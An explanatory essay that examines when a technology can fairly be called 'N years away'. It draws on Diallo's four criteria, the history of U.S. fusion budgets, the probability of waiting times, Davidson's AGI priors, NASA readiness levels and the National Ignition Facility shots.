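# Criteria for calling a technology "N years away", and how they apply to AI

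## The "years away" habit and the four criteria proposed against it

An N-years claim is a forecast that a technology will arrive in a stated number of years, such as the claim that fusion power is twenty years away, a new cancer treatment five, or human-level artificial intelligence ten. Scientists, company founders and journalists often make these claims, and governments and investors sometimes plan around them. In *5 Years Away* (2025), Ibrahim Diallo proposed a minimum standard for them. He argued that nobody should call a technology "five years away" unless someone has shown that it works at some scale, the remaining engineering problems are known, existing knowledge offers ways to solve them, and there is some prospect that the technology will make money. Diallo did not test the standard, so it remains an open question whether these four criteria separate credible forecasts from empty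 ones.

### Five to ten years

Grace Ballenger and Aaron Mak searched old press releases and technology articles for Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) and listed 81 predictions, nearly all of them for "five to 10 years" ahead. The predictions date from 1987 to 2017 and cover holographic storage, tires made from dandelion latex, snake-like rescue robots and shops without employees. Ballenger and Mak thought this range was popular because it is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that almost nobody will check later.

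They also noticed that many forecasters confused a device's invention with its wide adoption. Mark Zuckerberg said in March 2014 that virtual reality might take five to ten years to become commonplace. By September 2017 anyone could buy a headset, but an Oculus Rift cost about $360, which Slate considered too much for most people. His forecast had not yet failed, because more than six of the ten years remained. A clearer example is Andy Cohen's April 1998 forecast about groceries. He told the New York Post that "all ordering" would be online, whether in five years or ten. Online grocery shopping did become available, but another entry on the same list, from August 2015, puts it at only about 2 percent of total grocery sales. Stuart Skorman made a more accurate forecast in 1997, when he predicted that film fans would download movies straight to their screens within five to ten years. The article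 that carried his forecast also predicted, incorrectly, that Reel.com would be one of the first companies to offer this.

Ballenger and Mak warned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions. They also selected predictions because they used the phrase, and did not score the outcomes, so the list can't be used to work out how often five-to-ten-year claims come true or whether claims with other numbers do better.

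Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield studied news coverage of stem cell research. Of the stories that gave a timeline, 69% promised therapies within five to ten years or sooner, according to The Hospitalist. Kamenova said that, by comparison, a new drug takes an average of 12 years to get from the laboratory to the market. In an interview for the University of Alberta's *Don't Believe the Stem Cell Hype* (2016), Caulfield partly blamed journalists, who often press researchers for a date.

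That 69% applies only to stories that gave a timeline, and many stories don't. In *Ocular gene transfer in the spotlight*, Benjaminy and Bubela (2014) read 158 newspaper articles about gene therapy for inherited blindness and found no timeline in 87% of them. So the habit seems to lie in which number people choose when they give a timeline. One article that gave a timeline quoted an ophthalmologist at the University of Pennsylvania who hoped that human trials would begin within about two years, which meant 2003, but the first trials began in 2007.

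The web comic xkcd jokes about the habit in a table titled "Researcher Translation". In the table, a researcher who says consumers will have a technology in five years means that the interesting research problems are solved and the rest is "just business". Ten years means that the inventing isn't finished, and twenty-five years or more means that nobody has conclusively proven the technology impossible. "The fourth quarter of next year" means that the project will be canceled in six months. A caption adds that a technology "20 years away" will stay 20 years away indefinitely. The *Researcher Translation* page on the fan wiki explain xkcd gives fusion power as the example, explaining that the obstacles look harder the more closely people examine them.

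The comic isn't evidence about forecasting, but it makes the serious point that the number of years reflects what has been invented, what hasn't, and which parts of the work the speaker has glossed over. Under Diallo's criteria, the speaker would state these things openly.

### The four criteria

Diallo is a software developer in California who has blogged since April 2013, according to his *About Me* page. His post *5 Years Away*, which his *Blog Archive* dates to 18 October 2025, is a short personal essay that cites no sources. It opens with complaints that artificial general intelligence has been five years away for a decade, that the Tesla Roadster has been five years away since 2014, and that Tesla promised a fully self-driving car by 2017. Much like Slate eight years earlier, Diallo explains the number by saying that we can easily picture ourselves five years from now, that ambitious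 goals seem plausible at that distance, and that most people have forgotten the forecast by the time the date arrives. This is believable, though neither he nor Slate offers psychological evidence for it.

His remedy is a list of things that must hold, "at a minimum", before anyone uses the label:

1. Someone has demonstrated a proof of concept, even if only at a small scale.
2. The major engineering challenges that remain have been identified.
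3. There are reasonable pathways past those challenges using existing knowledge.
4. There is at least a "semblance of economic viability on the horizon".

Diallo calls anything less "speculation dressed up as prediction". He imagines two speakers to illustrate the difference. The first has a prototype that works in the lab and now needs to scale up manufacturing, and Diallo allows that this "may in fact be five years away". The second needs several fundamental breakthroughs in physics before the device is possible, and is on a science fiction timeline.

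Some of the forecasters on Slate's list already talked like the first speaker. Jason Holt, who worked on carbon nanotube membranes for purifying water, said in 2006 that they could reach the market in five to ten years. He named the remaining challenge, making usable amounts of the material, and called the fabrication process "inherently scalable". Abidemi Bolu Ajiboye said in March 2017 that a system that lets paralyzed people move their muscles with brain signals could clear all its technical hurdles in five to ten years, or by March 2027 at the latest, because it needed no significant new discoveries. Both statements take the form Diallo asks for. But "inherently scalable" is itself a forecast, and it came from the person with the most at stake. The essay leaves open who decides whether a pathway is reasonable, though a good deal depends on it.

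The other terms are also loose, because they leave open how small the demonstration may be, which challenges are major, and what a semblance of viability means in a budget. Engineers have stricter scales for some of these judgments, such as the technology readiness levels that NASA first developed. Each criterion needs a tighter definition before anyone can apply it to a hard case.

Diallo writes "only if", so the four criteria are necessary for calling a technology "N years away" but not sufficient, and his phrase "may in fact" is consistent with that reading. The criteria also don't give a value for N. A working prototype with well-understood problems might need three years or thirty, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as a construction schedule, a trend in costs, or the record of similar projects.

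The third criterion is also in tension with Diallo's objection that "5 years away" predictions assume linear progress, whereas transformative technologies need leaps and discoveries that we can't yet foresee. If every transformative technology needed such leaps up to the day it arrived, none could ever meet the criterion, and the standard would be useful only for minor improvements. A milder reading is that the leaps come early and the criteria apply once they are over. That fits his two speakers better, and it makes the standard depend mostly on the distinction between engineering problems and scientific unknowns. It also fits his treatment of AI, where he praises the computer scientist Andrew Ng for saying that AGI might be decades, hundreds or even thousands of years away because several fundamental breakthroughs are still missing.

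Diallo would like forecasters to say "This will be ready in 5 years, assuming we solve X, Y, and Z." Listeners can then examine each assumption separately, ask whether it is a matter of engineering or of unknown science, and check on progress before the five years are up. But a forecaster who misses the date can point to an unsolved Y and claim never to have been wrong, so the assumptions need dates or probabilities of their own. For many technologies, Diallo prefers to give no number and answer that we don't know yet but can say what has to happen first.

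He thinks the matter deserves some care because inflated predictions can distort public policy and investment, and because each broken promise reduces trust in the whole field. He adds that people who expect fusion soon may neglect the renewable energy they could build today. These harms are plausible, but he gives no evidence for them.

### Two ways the criteria could fail

A technology might satisfy all four criteria and still not arrive. Diallo gives a possible example in *Why We Don't Have Flying Cars*, posted two days after the first essay, where he points out that flying cars exist and that we call them helicopters. Helicopters work, and their engineering is familiar. Most households don't have one because helicopters are expensive and noisy, need skilled pilots, are dangerous if the engine fails, and would be hard to direct over a city by the thousands. They are also regulated accordingly.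 The expense belongs under economic viability. Noise and air traffic control might loosely count as engineering challenges, but public tolerance and the law have no obvious place on the list.

Paul Moller's SkyCar shows how this affects a forecast. Fortune's *flying cars* (2015) reported that Moller had spent decades and $200 million on a vehicle that flew, though not very far, and that he had no model on the market. He still predicted that flying cars, mostly rentals, would be mainstream in about five years. His vehicle was a demonstration of sorts. The other criteria, particularly the fourth, might have ruled out his forecast, but a generous judge could have accepted it because carbon fiber and flight computers were getting cheaper, which Fortune also mentioned.

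The opposite error is to dismiss a technology that then arrives early. In May 2017 MIT Technology Review asked Dave Churchill when a program would beat a professional at the video game StarCraft. He estimated five to ten years, but added that most Go experts would have said the same about beating the world champion a month before AlphaGo, the program that beat top players of the board game Go. Diallo wrote his criteria to counter optimism. They don't guard against this second mistake, and they could encourage it when a method starts to work before anyone can lay out the path. A few anecdotes can't show how often either error happens, so answering that would require checking the track record of forecasts.

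### What the AI cases need

AGI is the first example in Diallo's essay, and AI forecasts use a few technical terms. A model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data, rather than from rules that programmers wrote, as in older software. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT train mostly on text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high to be distinguished, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and RAND researchers checked it. Because of saturation, some researchers instead measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on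 how long the task takes a skilled person.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work, but more precise definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter, cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a score on which 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These scores cannot be converted into years, because the last abilities may be much harder than the first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the full range of human cognitive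 capabilities as its standard and says it is unclear how to tell how far away current systems are.

Some researchers doubt that there is a single threshold. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the division of AI into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality. A system at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains, and a system at the fifth can do all human cognitive tasks. A forecaster could mean either level by "AGI".

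Forecast dates vary greatly with the choice of milestone. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

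## What a claim of "N years away" asserts

Someone who says that a technology is twenty years away usually doesn't specify which event would count as its arrival, how probable that event is by the date given, or how much money and effort the date assumes. Two people can agree about every fact and still give different numbers because they make different assumptions about these things. A decade later, the estimate may still be twenty years under some reasonable assumptions, rather than ten, and under others it may be longer.

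### Which event counts as arrival

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who confuse time scales without noticing. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes another 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years. Hype changes much faster. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses, but by the time he wrote the essay, almost all the AI advertisements he saw on buses were about them.

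Self-driving cars show how far apart these events can be. In 1987, Brooks saw a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. When he wrote the essay, he could hail a Waymo in San Francisco, where the company had a license for about 4,000 vehicles, a scale he called tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. A 1980 forecast of "seven years" would have been right for the demonstration but decades too early for wide use.

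Brooks's figures are round numbers drawn from examples that he picked, and they depend on which event he chooses as the endpoint. He counts Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991, as slow because Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, but he also says that every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years. His general point still holds, since a demonstration and wide use are different events, but "20 years" is a rough figure rather than a measured constant.

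Steve Newman raised the same issue for AGI in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 blog post on Second Thoughts. He wrote that the nuclear era began at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, when the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico. He expects no such moment for AGI, and lists ten attributes that could each define its arrival: cost, availability, quality, independence from human help, speed, training, fitness for real workplaces, reliability and safety, physical bodies, and adoption.

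Cost is the clearest example. Newman calls a human-level system a laboratory curiosity if it costs $1,000 an hour to run, but profoundly transformative at $1 an hour. He used two trends from research at the time, in which computation per dollar was improving by about 27% a year and AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about tenfold every two years, so a thousandfold drop would take about six years. He warned that the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour and that neither trend had to continue. Even on his favorable assumptions, two forecasters who expect identical progress could give dates six years apart if one means the first system in a lab and the other means a system cheap enough for practical use.

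The difference can be much larger than that. Newman discusses a paper that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at under 1%. Its definition required human-level robots to be available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. Someone who expects a single disembodied AGI in a data center by 2043 doesn't contradict that estimate. Newman therefore asks forecasters to map out the rollout instead of giving one date. He thinks the whole process will probably take decades, though he concedes that a true AGI might shorten parts of it, for instance by learning a hospital's peculiar systems on its own, as a new employee does.

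### Median, best guess or target

Even when the event is clearly defined, N can stand for several different statistics. Suppose that a technology that has not yet arrived has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The most likely single year is the next one, because the technology can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived before then. The median, when arrival becomes more likely than not, falls in the fourteenth year, since 0.95 to the fourteenth power is 0.49. The average wait is 20 years (derived below), and the chance of arrival within those 20 years is 64%. Three honest forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore say "one year", "fourteen years" and "twenty years".

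A target, by contrast, is a date that managers choose partly to set a pace for staff and suppliers. It may be achievable only if everything goes well, so it need not be anyone's median estimate. Listeners often can't tell whether a date is a target or a forecast, particularly when a company founder gives it. The simplest remedy is to attach a probability, such as "a 50% chance by 2040". Giving both a 10% date and a 90% date is better, because the two together also show how unsure the forecaster is.

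### One reactor, five budgets

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives a forecast for reactors that would make electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei inside magnetic fields, and it states the forecast's conditions unusually fully. It defines arrival as the operation of a demonstration reactor that commercial plants could readily follow. It then describes five ways of running the program, called Logics, which differ mainly in funding, and gives each its own date.

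| Program | How it would run | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of effort | Might never be built | No total listed |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for funds | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive; ample but limited funds | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated; many problems tackled in parallel | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
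| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

So on the same day in 1976, the same experts said that a demonstration reactor was about 14 years away, that it was about 22 years away, and that it might never come. Logic II was slower than Logic IV and would have cost more in total, because the laboratories would have had to cover their running costs for twelve more years. But its annual cost would have peaked at $855 million instead of $1.3 billion. A government that sets budgets one year at a time may well prefer the slower and more expensive program.

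The date depended on technical results as well as money. The planners worked out Logic III in detail and gave 1998 as the reference date for the tokamak, the donut-shaped device they considered most promising. Better results in physics and engineering would bring it forward to 1995, and worse results would delay it to 2005. The planners described these dates as aims and attached no probabilities to them, so we can't tell from the plan how likely they thought 1998 was.

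Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the administration chose a slower pace and smaller budgets than the late-1990s date required. Congress passed a law in 1980 that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but didn't appropriate the funds to meet it. For fiscal 1986 the plan called for $794 million under Logic III and $506 million under Logic II, both in 1978 dollars. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, the program received $361.5 million that year. That was less than even the slower Logic II program called for, before adjusting for eight years of inflation.

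In 1984 a House committee complained that the Department of Energy was saying practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Only four years earlier, Congress had passed a law calling for a demonstration reactor within 20 years. Part of the increase may be because practical power is a more demanding goal than a demonstration reactor. In 1990 an advisory panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant. According to Dean (2004), *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the panel assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million in fiscal 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The American Institute of Physics reported that a presidential panel in 1995 still found the 2025 date reasonable "if the necessary funds are available". Congress then cut the 1996 budget to $244 million.

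There is evidence against the view that fusion would have arrived on time if Congress had paid for it. Stephen Dean leans toward that view, and he is well informed but not neutral, because he chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan. According to Rowberg, the program's earliest date for a demonstration reactor had already slipped from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s in 1974, during a decade of rising budgets. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1979) noted that earlier predictions had been too optimistic and that parts of fusion were still basic research. They thought it premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems ahead.

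Nobody can settle the question, because the money never came. The conditional form that Diallo recommends has the same weakness. Still, the 1976 plan was more useful than a bare "twenty years". A reader in 1986 could compare the budget with the plan's figures and see that the reactor would not be running in 1998.

### Why some forecasts never come closer

Missing money accounts for part of fusion's drift, but a forecast can also stand still for purely mathematical reasons. The simplest case is a technology with a constant arrival rate of 1/20 a year. Call the average wait W. One year always has to pass. After it, there is a 19/20 chance that the technology has not arrived, and then the wait starts over from exactly the same position. This gives

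W = 1 + (19/20) × W.

Subtracting (19/20) × W from both sides leaves W/20 = 1, so W = 20. The equation doesn't include the number of years people have already waited, so after ten years of failure, which will happen about 60% of the time, the average further wait is still 20 years. If the arrival rate is constant, a forecaster who says "twenty years" at the beginning and again a decade later has made no mistake. This could describe a technology that depends on one lucky discovery, where a failed search yields no partial progress.

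The uncertainty is as large as the wait itself. To see this, divide time into very short steps and let p be the small chance of arrival in each. By the same argument as before, the average wait is 1/p steps. Let S be the average of the squared wait. One step passes, and with chance 1 − p a fresh wait follows it, so

S = 1 + 2(1 − p)/p + (1 − p)S, which gives S = (2 − p)/p².

The variance is S minus the square of the average, or (1 − p)/p². When p is very small, this is nearly 1/p², so the standard deviation is nearly 1/p, which is the average. Statisticians call such a wait exponential. An exponential wait that averages 20 years has a standard deviation of 20 years.

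Now suppose the technology instead needs five known stages in sequence, each taking an exponentially distributed time that averages 4 years. The expected wait is again 5 × 4 = 20 years. If the stages are independent, their variances add, so the total variance is 5 × 4² = 80 and the standard deviation is √80, or about 9 years. Both technologies are "twenty years away" on average, but the staged one's arrival date is less than half as uncertain.

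The expected wait in the staged forecast can also fall, but only when a stage is finished. When two stages are finished, three remain, and the expected wait is 3 × 4 = 12 years. If ten years pass and the first stage is still unfinished, the expected wait is still 20 years, because each stage has its own constant arrival rate.

The 1976 fusion plan had this structure. Its main tokamak path consisted of a test reactor at Princeton in 1981, a prototype in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Dean reports that the United States never built another major facility of this kind after the Princeton machine. On the planners' schedule, the demonstration reactor was 17 years away when the Princeton machine was due to start, and it would remain 17 years away until someone began the next machine.

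An outsider who can't see which stages are finished, but is certain that there are five averaging 4 years each, can still lower the estimate as time passes, because some stages have probably been completed. If the technology hasn't arrived after ten years, the expected remaining wait is about 11.5 years. If it hasn't arrived after forty, the expected wait is about 6 years. But these figures depend entirely on the assumptions about the number and pace of the stages, and after forty years a sensible person would have begun to doubt that there were only five. Lowering N just because time has passed therefore relies on an untested model. To lower it based on evidence, people need to be able to observe the stages, for instance by checking whether a reactor has achieved ignition.

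Most forecasters don't know the arrival rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed initially treating every possible yearly chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Under this assumption, the unknown yearly chance can be modeled as a random number between 0 and 1. Each year then gets its own random number from the same range, and the year is a success if its number is lower than the unknown chance. The first n years all fail only if the unknown chance is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all n years fail is 1/(n + 1).

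By the same reasoning, n + k failures in a row have probability 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that a technology which has failed for n years will fail for k more:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

With k = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). The median wait is the value of k at which the expression equals 1/2. Then n + k + 1 = 2(n + 1), so k = n + 1. After ten years of failure the median further wait is 11 years, and after fifty it is 51. Each year of failure moves the median date two years later, because it is evidence that the technology is hard. The average wait is infinite, because very low arrival rates remain possible, so a forecaster using this model has to quote the median.

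### Davidson's priors for AGI

Tom Davidson applied this third model to AGI in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. His figures reflect events only through the end of 2020. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition answers part of Newman's question, since a system that costs $1,000 an hour would usually not qualify, but it doesn't require the programs to be widely deployed.

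Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research is generally thought to have begun, and had learned each year only what resources were going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 0.8. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

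He rejected this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research goals rarely succeed that fast. He replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with a larger number, m, so the chance of success after N failures becomes 1/(N + m) and the chance in the first year is 1/m. He called the result a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability that uses some general knowledge about technologies but nothing about the current state of this one.

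Davidson chose m by judgment, based mainly on the record of ambitious goals in science and engineering. He thought such a goal deserves at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which makes the first-year chance at least 1/1000. He also gave some weight to the rarity of technologies that transform work and society. He counted only two good examples, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derived from them a ceiling of about 1/100. He settled on 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

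Giving a single number of years would be misleading here. By the same steps as before, the median further wait is N + m − 1, which is 363 years with Davidson's numbers. "AGI is 363 years away" and "there is a 4% chance of AGI within 16 years" would describe the same beliefs.

Davidson then allowed for the rapid growth of the field. In one version, he counted a trial each time the number of AI researchers grew by 4%, the typical yearly growth of a research field, rather than each calendar year. He estimated that the number was growing by 11% a year, which meant nearly three trials a year and raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%. A version based on the computation used in AI research gave 15%. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives his overall figures, which also allow for an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20%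 by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

Such a prior ignores what people know about the technology. Davidson illustrates this problem with Laplace's rule using the example of a new building that has stood for a month. The rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but anyone who knows about buildings expects it to stand for many years. He acknowledges that his own framework also leaves out how good AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which some people consider the most important evidence available. In 2021 he thought that including this evidence would lower the near-term probabilities, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI.

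The same omission now has the opposite effect. In the calendar-year version, 2021 to 2025 count as five more failures, which lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1/364 to 1/369. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both came out in those years, but the calculation leaves out how much higher GPT-5 scored on the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It would be strange to conclude from that period only that AGI is slightly harder than it seemed. Davidson meant the prior as a starting point, to be adjusted with more specific evidence. It does show that decades of failure alone are a poor reason to put the chance of AGI in the near future close to zero.

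Davidson also tried a staged version, in which researchers must complete several steps in order before AGI arrives. After the first few decades, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because he made no assumption about how many steps were already finished in 2020, and only one could have remained. Adding stages to a forecast changes little unless the forecaster can say which are done.

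## Proof of concept

Diallo's first criterion is a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration, at any scale, that the principle of a technology can be made to work. American aeronautical engineers were already using the term in the 1960s. At a congressional hearing in December 1969, it meant a phase of development in which engineers build and test experimental hardware to show whether a new concept is feasible. Under this definition, someone has to build something, so a calculation isn't enough. The hardware can be slow, expensive and unreliable as long as it shows that the idea can work.

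A proof of concept comes much later in the development of a drug than in that of an aircraft wing, because drug developers usually reserve the term for early trials in people, including trials in up to 100 patients that look for a useful effect on the disease. When a compound has only been shown to act on the intended molecule, they call that "proof of mechanism".

### Nine levels of readiness

NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) place proof of concept more exactly, at level 3 of nine. Stan Sadin conceived the scale there in 1974, and it grew from seven levels to nine in the 1990s. The definitions below follow the summary in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007), and the example is a hypothetical new engine for a space probe.

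Levels 1 to 3 cover the idea and the first experiments. At level 1, physicists report a basic principle, for instance that an electric field can accelerate charged gas. At level 2, someone works out how an engine might use it. At level 3, analysis and laboratory experiments confirm that the critical function works, with a crude device producing measurable thrust.

At levels 4 to 6, engineers turn the experiment into a system. At level 4 the components work together on a laboratory bench, often as a "breadboard", a rough assembly not meant to fly. At level 5 they work in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber. Level 6 requires a prototype of the whole engine, or of a major subsystem, to work in such an environment.

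The last three levels concern real use. At level 7 a prototype runs in space, at level 8 the finished engine passes its flight tests, and at level 9 the engine has flown on a successful mission.

So a technology can meet Diallo's first criterion with six levels still to go. Many stall between levels 5 and 7, which engineers call the "valley of death", because testing under real conditions takes heavy industrial investment while important problems remain unsolved. The levels also show only the order of the steps, not how long each one takes. Going from level 3 to 4 might take a few months and going from 6 to 7 a decade, so a level doesn't convert directly into a number of years.

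A level also applies only to a particular use. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a reference sheet from the Swiss government's research secretariat (SBFI), defines maturity "in the context of a specific system, application and operational environment". Our engine might be at level 9 for small probes and at level 3 for a crewed ship that needs a thousand times the thrust.

### What doesn't count

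An existence proof is evidence that something is possible, but it doesn't show how to build it. The human brain is the usual existence proof for AGI. It rules out the view that no physical object could have general intelligence, but it doesn't show which of its features engineers need to copy. Birds were an existence proof for flight throughout the centuries when people tried to fly and failed. That evidence was just as good in 1500 as in 1900, so it didn't help anyone estimate when people would succeed.

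A prototype comes later than a proof of concept. Bruce Carsten, an engineer who believed he had coined the term "proof-of-concept prototype" in 1984, used it for a circuit that only had to demonstrate feasibility, not serve as an early version of a production design. An ordinary prototype is an early version of the product, so its designers have to consider size, durability and manufacture. Operators of a pilot plant run an entire industrial process at reduced scale, partly to find faults and costs that don't appear in the laboratory.

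A staged demonstration can look like a proof of concept. The Mechanical Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in 1770, seemed to play chess, but a person hidden inside chose the moves. Most staging is milder, such as picking a task that suits the machine or showing only the best of many attempts. To judge whether a demonstration is a proof of concept, an observer needs to know whether the machine performed the critical function itself and how often it failed.

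### What the ignition shots proved

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder that holds a capsule of hydrogen fuel. X-rays from the heated cylinder compress the capsule until the hydrogen nuclei fuse. In December 2022, a shot achieved ignition for the first time, meaning that the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the best shot since then was on April 7, 2025.

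| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser energy delivered to the target | 2.05 megajoules | 2.08 megajoules |
| Fusion yield | 3.15 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules |
| Target gain (yield divided by laser energy) | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity drawn | About 300 megajoules | About 300 megajoules, assuming the same laser efficiency |
| Yield as a share of electricity drawn | About 1% | About 3% |

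Press accounts of these results conflicted. Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* called the facility the only fusion experiment that gives back more energy than it takes in, whereas Notebookcheck called the newer shots "still energy-negative". Both were right, because Gizmodo counted only the energy that reached the target as input, while the shots were energy-negative when measured against the electricity the facility drew.

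A power plant has to satisfy the second way of counting. Its output of electricity, divided by its input, is

laser efficiency × target gain × efficiency of turning heat into electricity.

The facility turns about 0.7% of its electricity into laser light on the target (2.08/300). If a plant could convert 40% of the fusion heat into electricity, the April 2025 shot, with its gain of 4.1, would have returned about 1% of the electricity it used (0.007 × 4.1 × 0.4). Breaking even with this laser would require a gain of about 360. With a 10% efficient laser, a gain of 25 would be enough to break even, but the plant would have no electricity left to sell.

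The 2022 shot therefore proved that lasers can make a capsule of fuel release more fusion energy than they put into it. A laser fusion power plant would also have to repeat the process rapidly and capture the heat, which the shot didn't demonstrate. A forecaster who says that fusion has its proof of concept should specify whether they mean the energy gain or the power plant.

Later shots made the first claim more secure. The April 2025 experiment retested a target design that had previously yielded only 5 megajoules. Livermore credits the improvement to a better target and better laser delivery, which suggests that small imperfections still greatly affect the yield. Successful shots have also worn the machine. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reported growing damage to the optics, and Livermore has lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while staff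 refurbish the equipment. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration approved an upgrade (NNSA, 2026) that Livermore expects to raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules and make yields above 30 megajoules possible. A 30-megajoule yield would mean a gain of about 12, well above today's record, but would equal only a tenth of the electricity that a shot uses now.

The facility's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons, and it is already used for that. On October 1, 2025, researchers used a 3.6-megajoule shot to expose samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the kind of neutron radiation they might encounter in a nuclear conflict. The facility wasn't designed as a power plant, and its laser is still an early experiment for generating electricity.

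### Does maturity at the start matter?

If readiness levels help predict dates, projects that begin with mature technology should finish closer to schedule. Dubos, Saleh and Braun checked this with data on 28 NASA programs. On average, programs that began at level 4 took 78% longer than planned, compared with 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. At these rates, a program planned for five years would take almost nine if it began at level 4 and about six if it began at level 7.

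They fitted a curve to the averages:

mean slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL).

Each extra level multiplies the expected slippage by e^(−0.56), or about 0.57, which cuts the delay by about 43%. The spread also narrows, because slippage at every level ranged from almost none to roughly two and a half times the average. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programs at levels 4 and 5 finished almost on time, and guessed that the managers had built generous margins into their schedules. They recommended that planners give a range of dates, with the risk attached to each, instead of a single date.

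The study has several weaknesses for judging N-years claims. It has about six programs per level and none that began at level 3, so the 155% slippage the curve would give for that level is untested in the sample. A canceled program has no final duration, so the study can't measure how often an immature technology never arrives. The most ambitious missions may also use the least mature technology and slip for other reasons, such as complexity or changing requirements.

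The readiness figures are also questionable. Each program's level was a cost-weighted average of its components' levels, rounded down, so 4.62 became 4. Averaging treats the levels as equal steps, which they aren't. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, questioned several of the original paper's assertions about schedule risk and how to model it. The downward trend is still plausible, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other fields.

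Military programs provide similar evidence. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) compared 23 technologies in defense and commercial projects. The Army's Comanche helicopter began with key technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and by the time of the report its development cost had grown by 101% and its schedule by 120%. The Army canceled it in 2004. Ford put voice-activated controls into a Jaguar only after they had reached level 8, and that project had no overrun. GAO picked its cases to illustrate good and bad practice, and a car's voice controls are much simpler than a combat helicopter, so maturity can't explain the whole difference.

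Both studies measure how badly people missed a schedule. A forecaster choosing N also needs to know how many years maturation takes. To study this, Deborah Peisen and Catherine Schulz interviewed NASA staff in 1999 and gathered case histories of aeronautical technologies. These histories are closer to what the forecaster needs, although people may misremember when a technology passed each stage. The starting point is also hard to date, since a basic principle may be known for decades before anyone thinks of using it.

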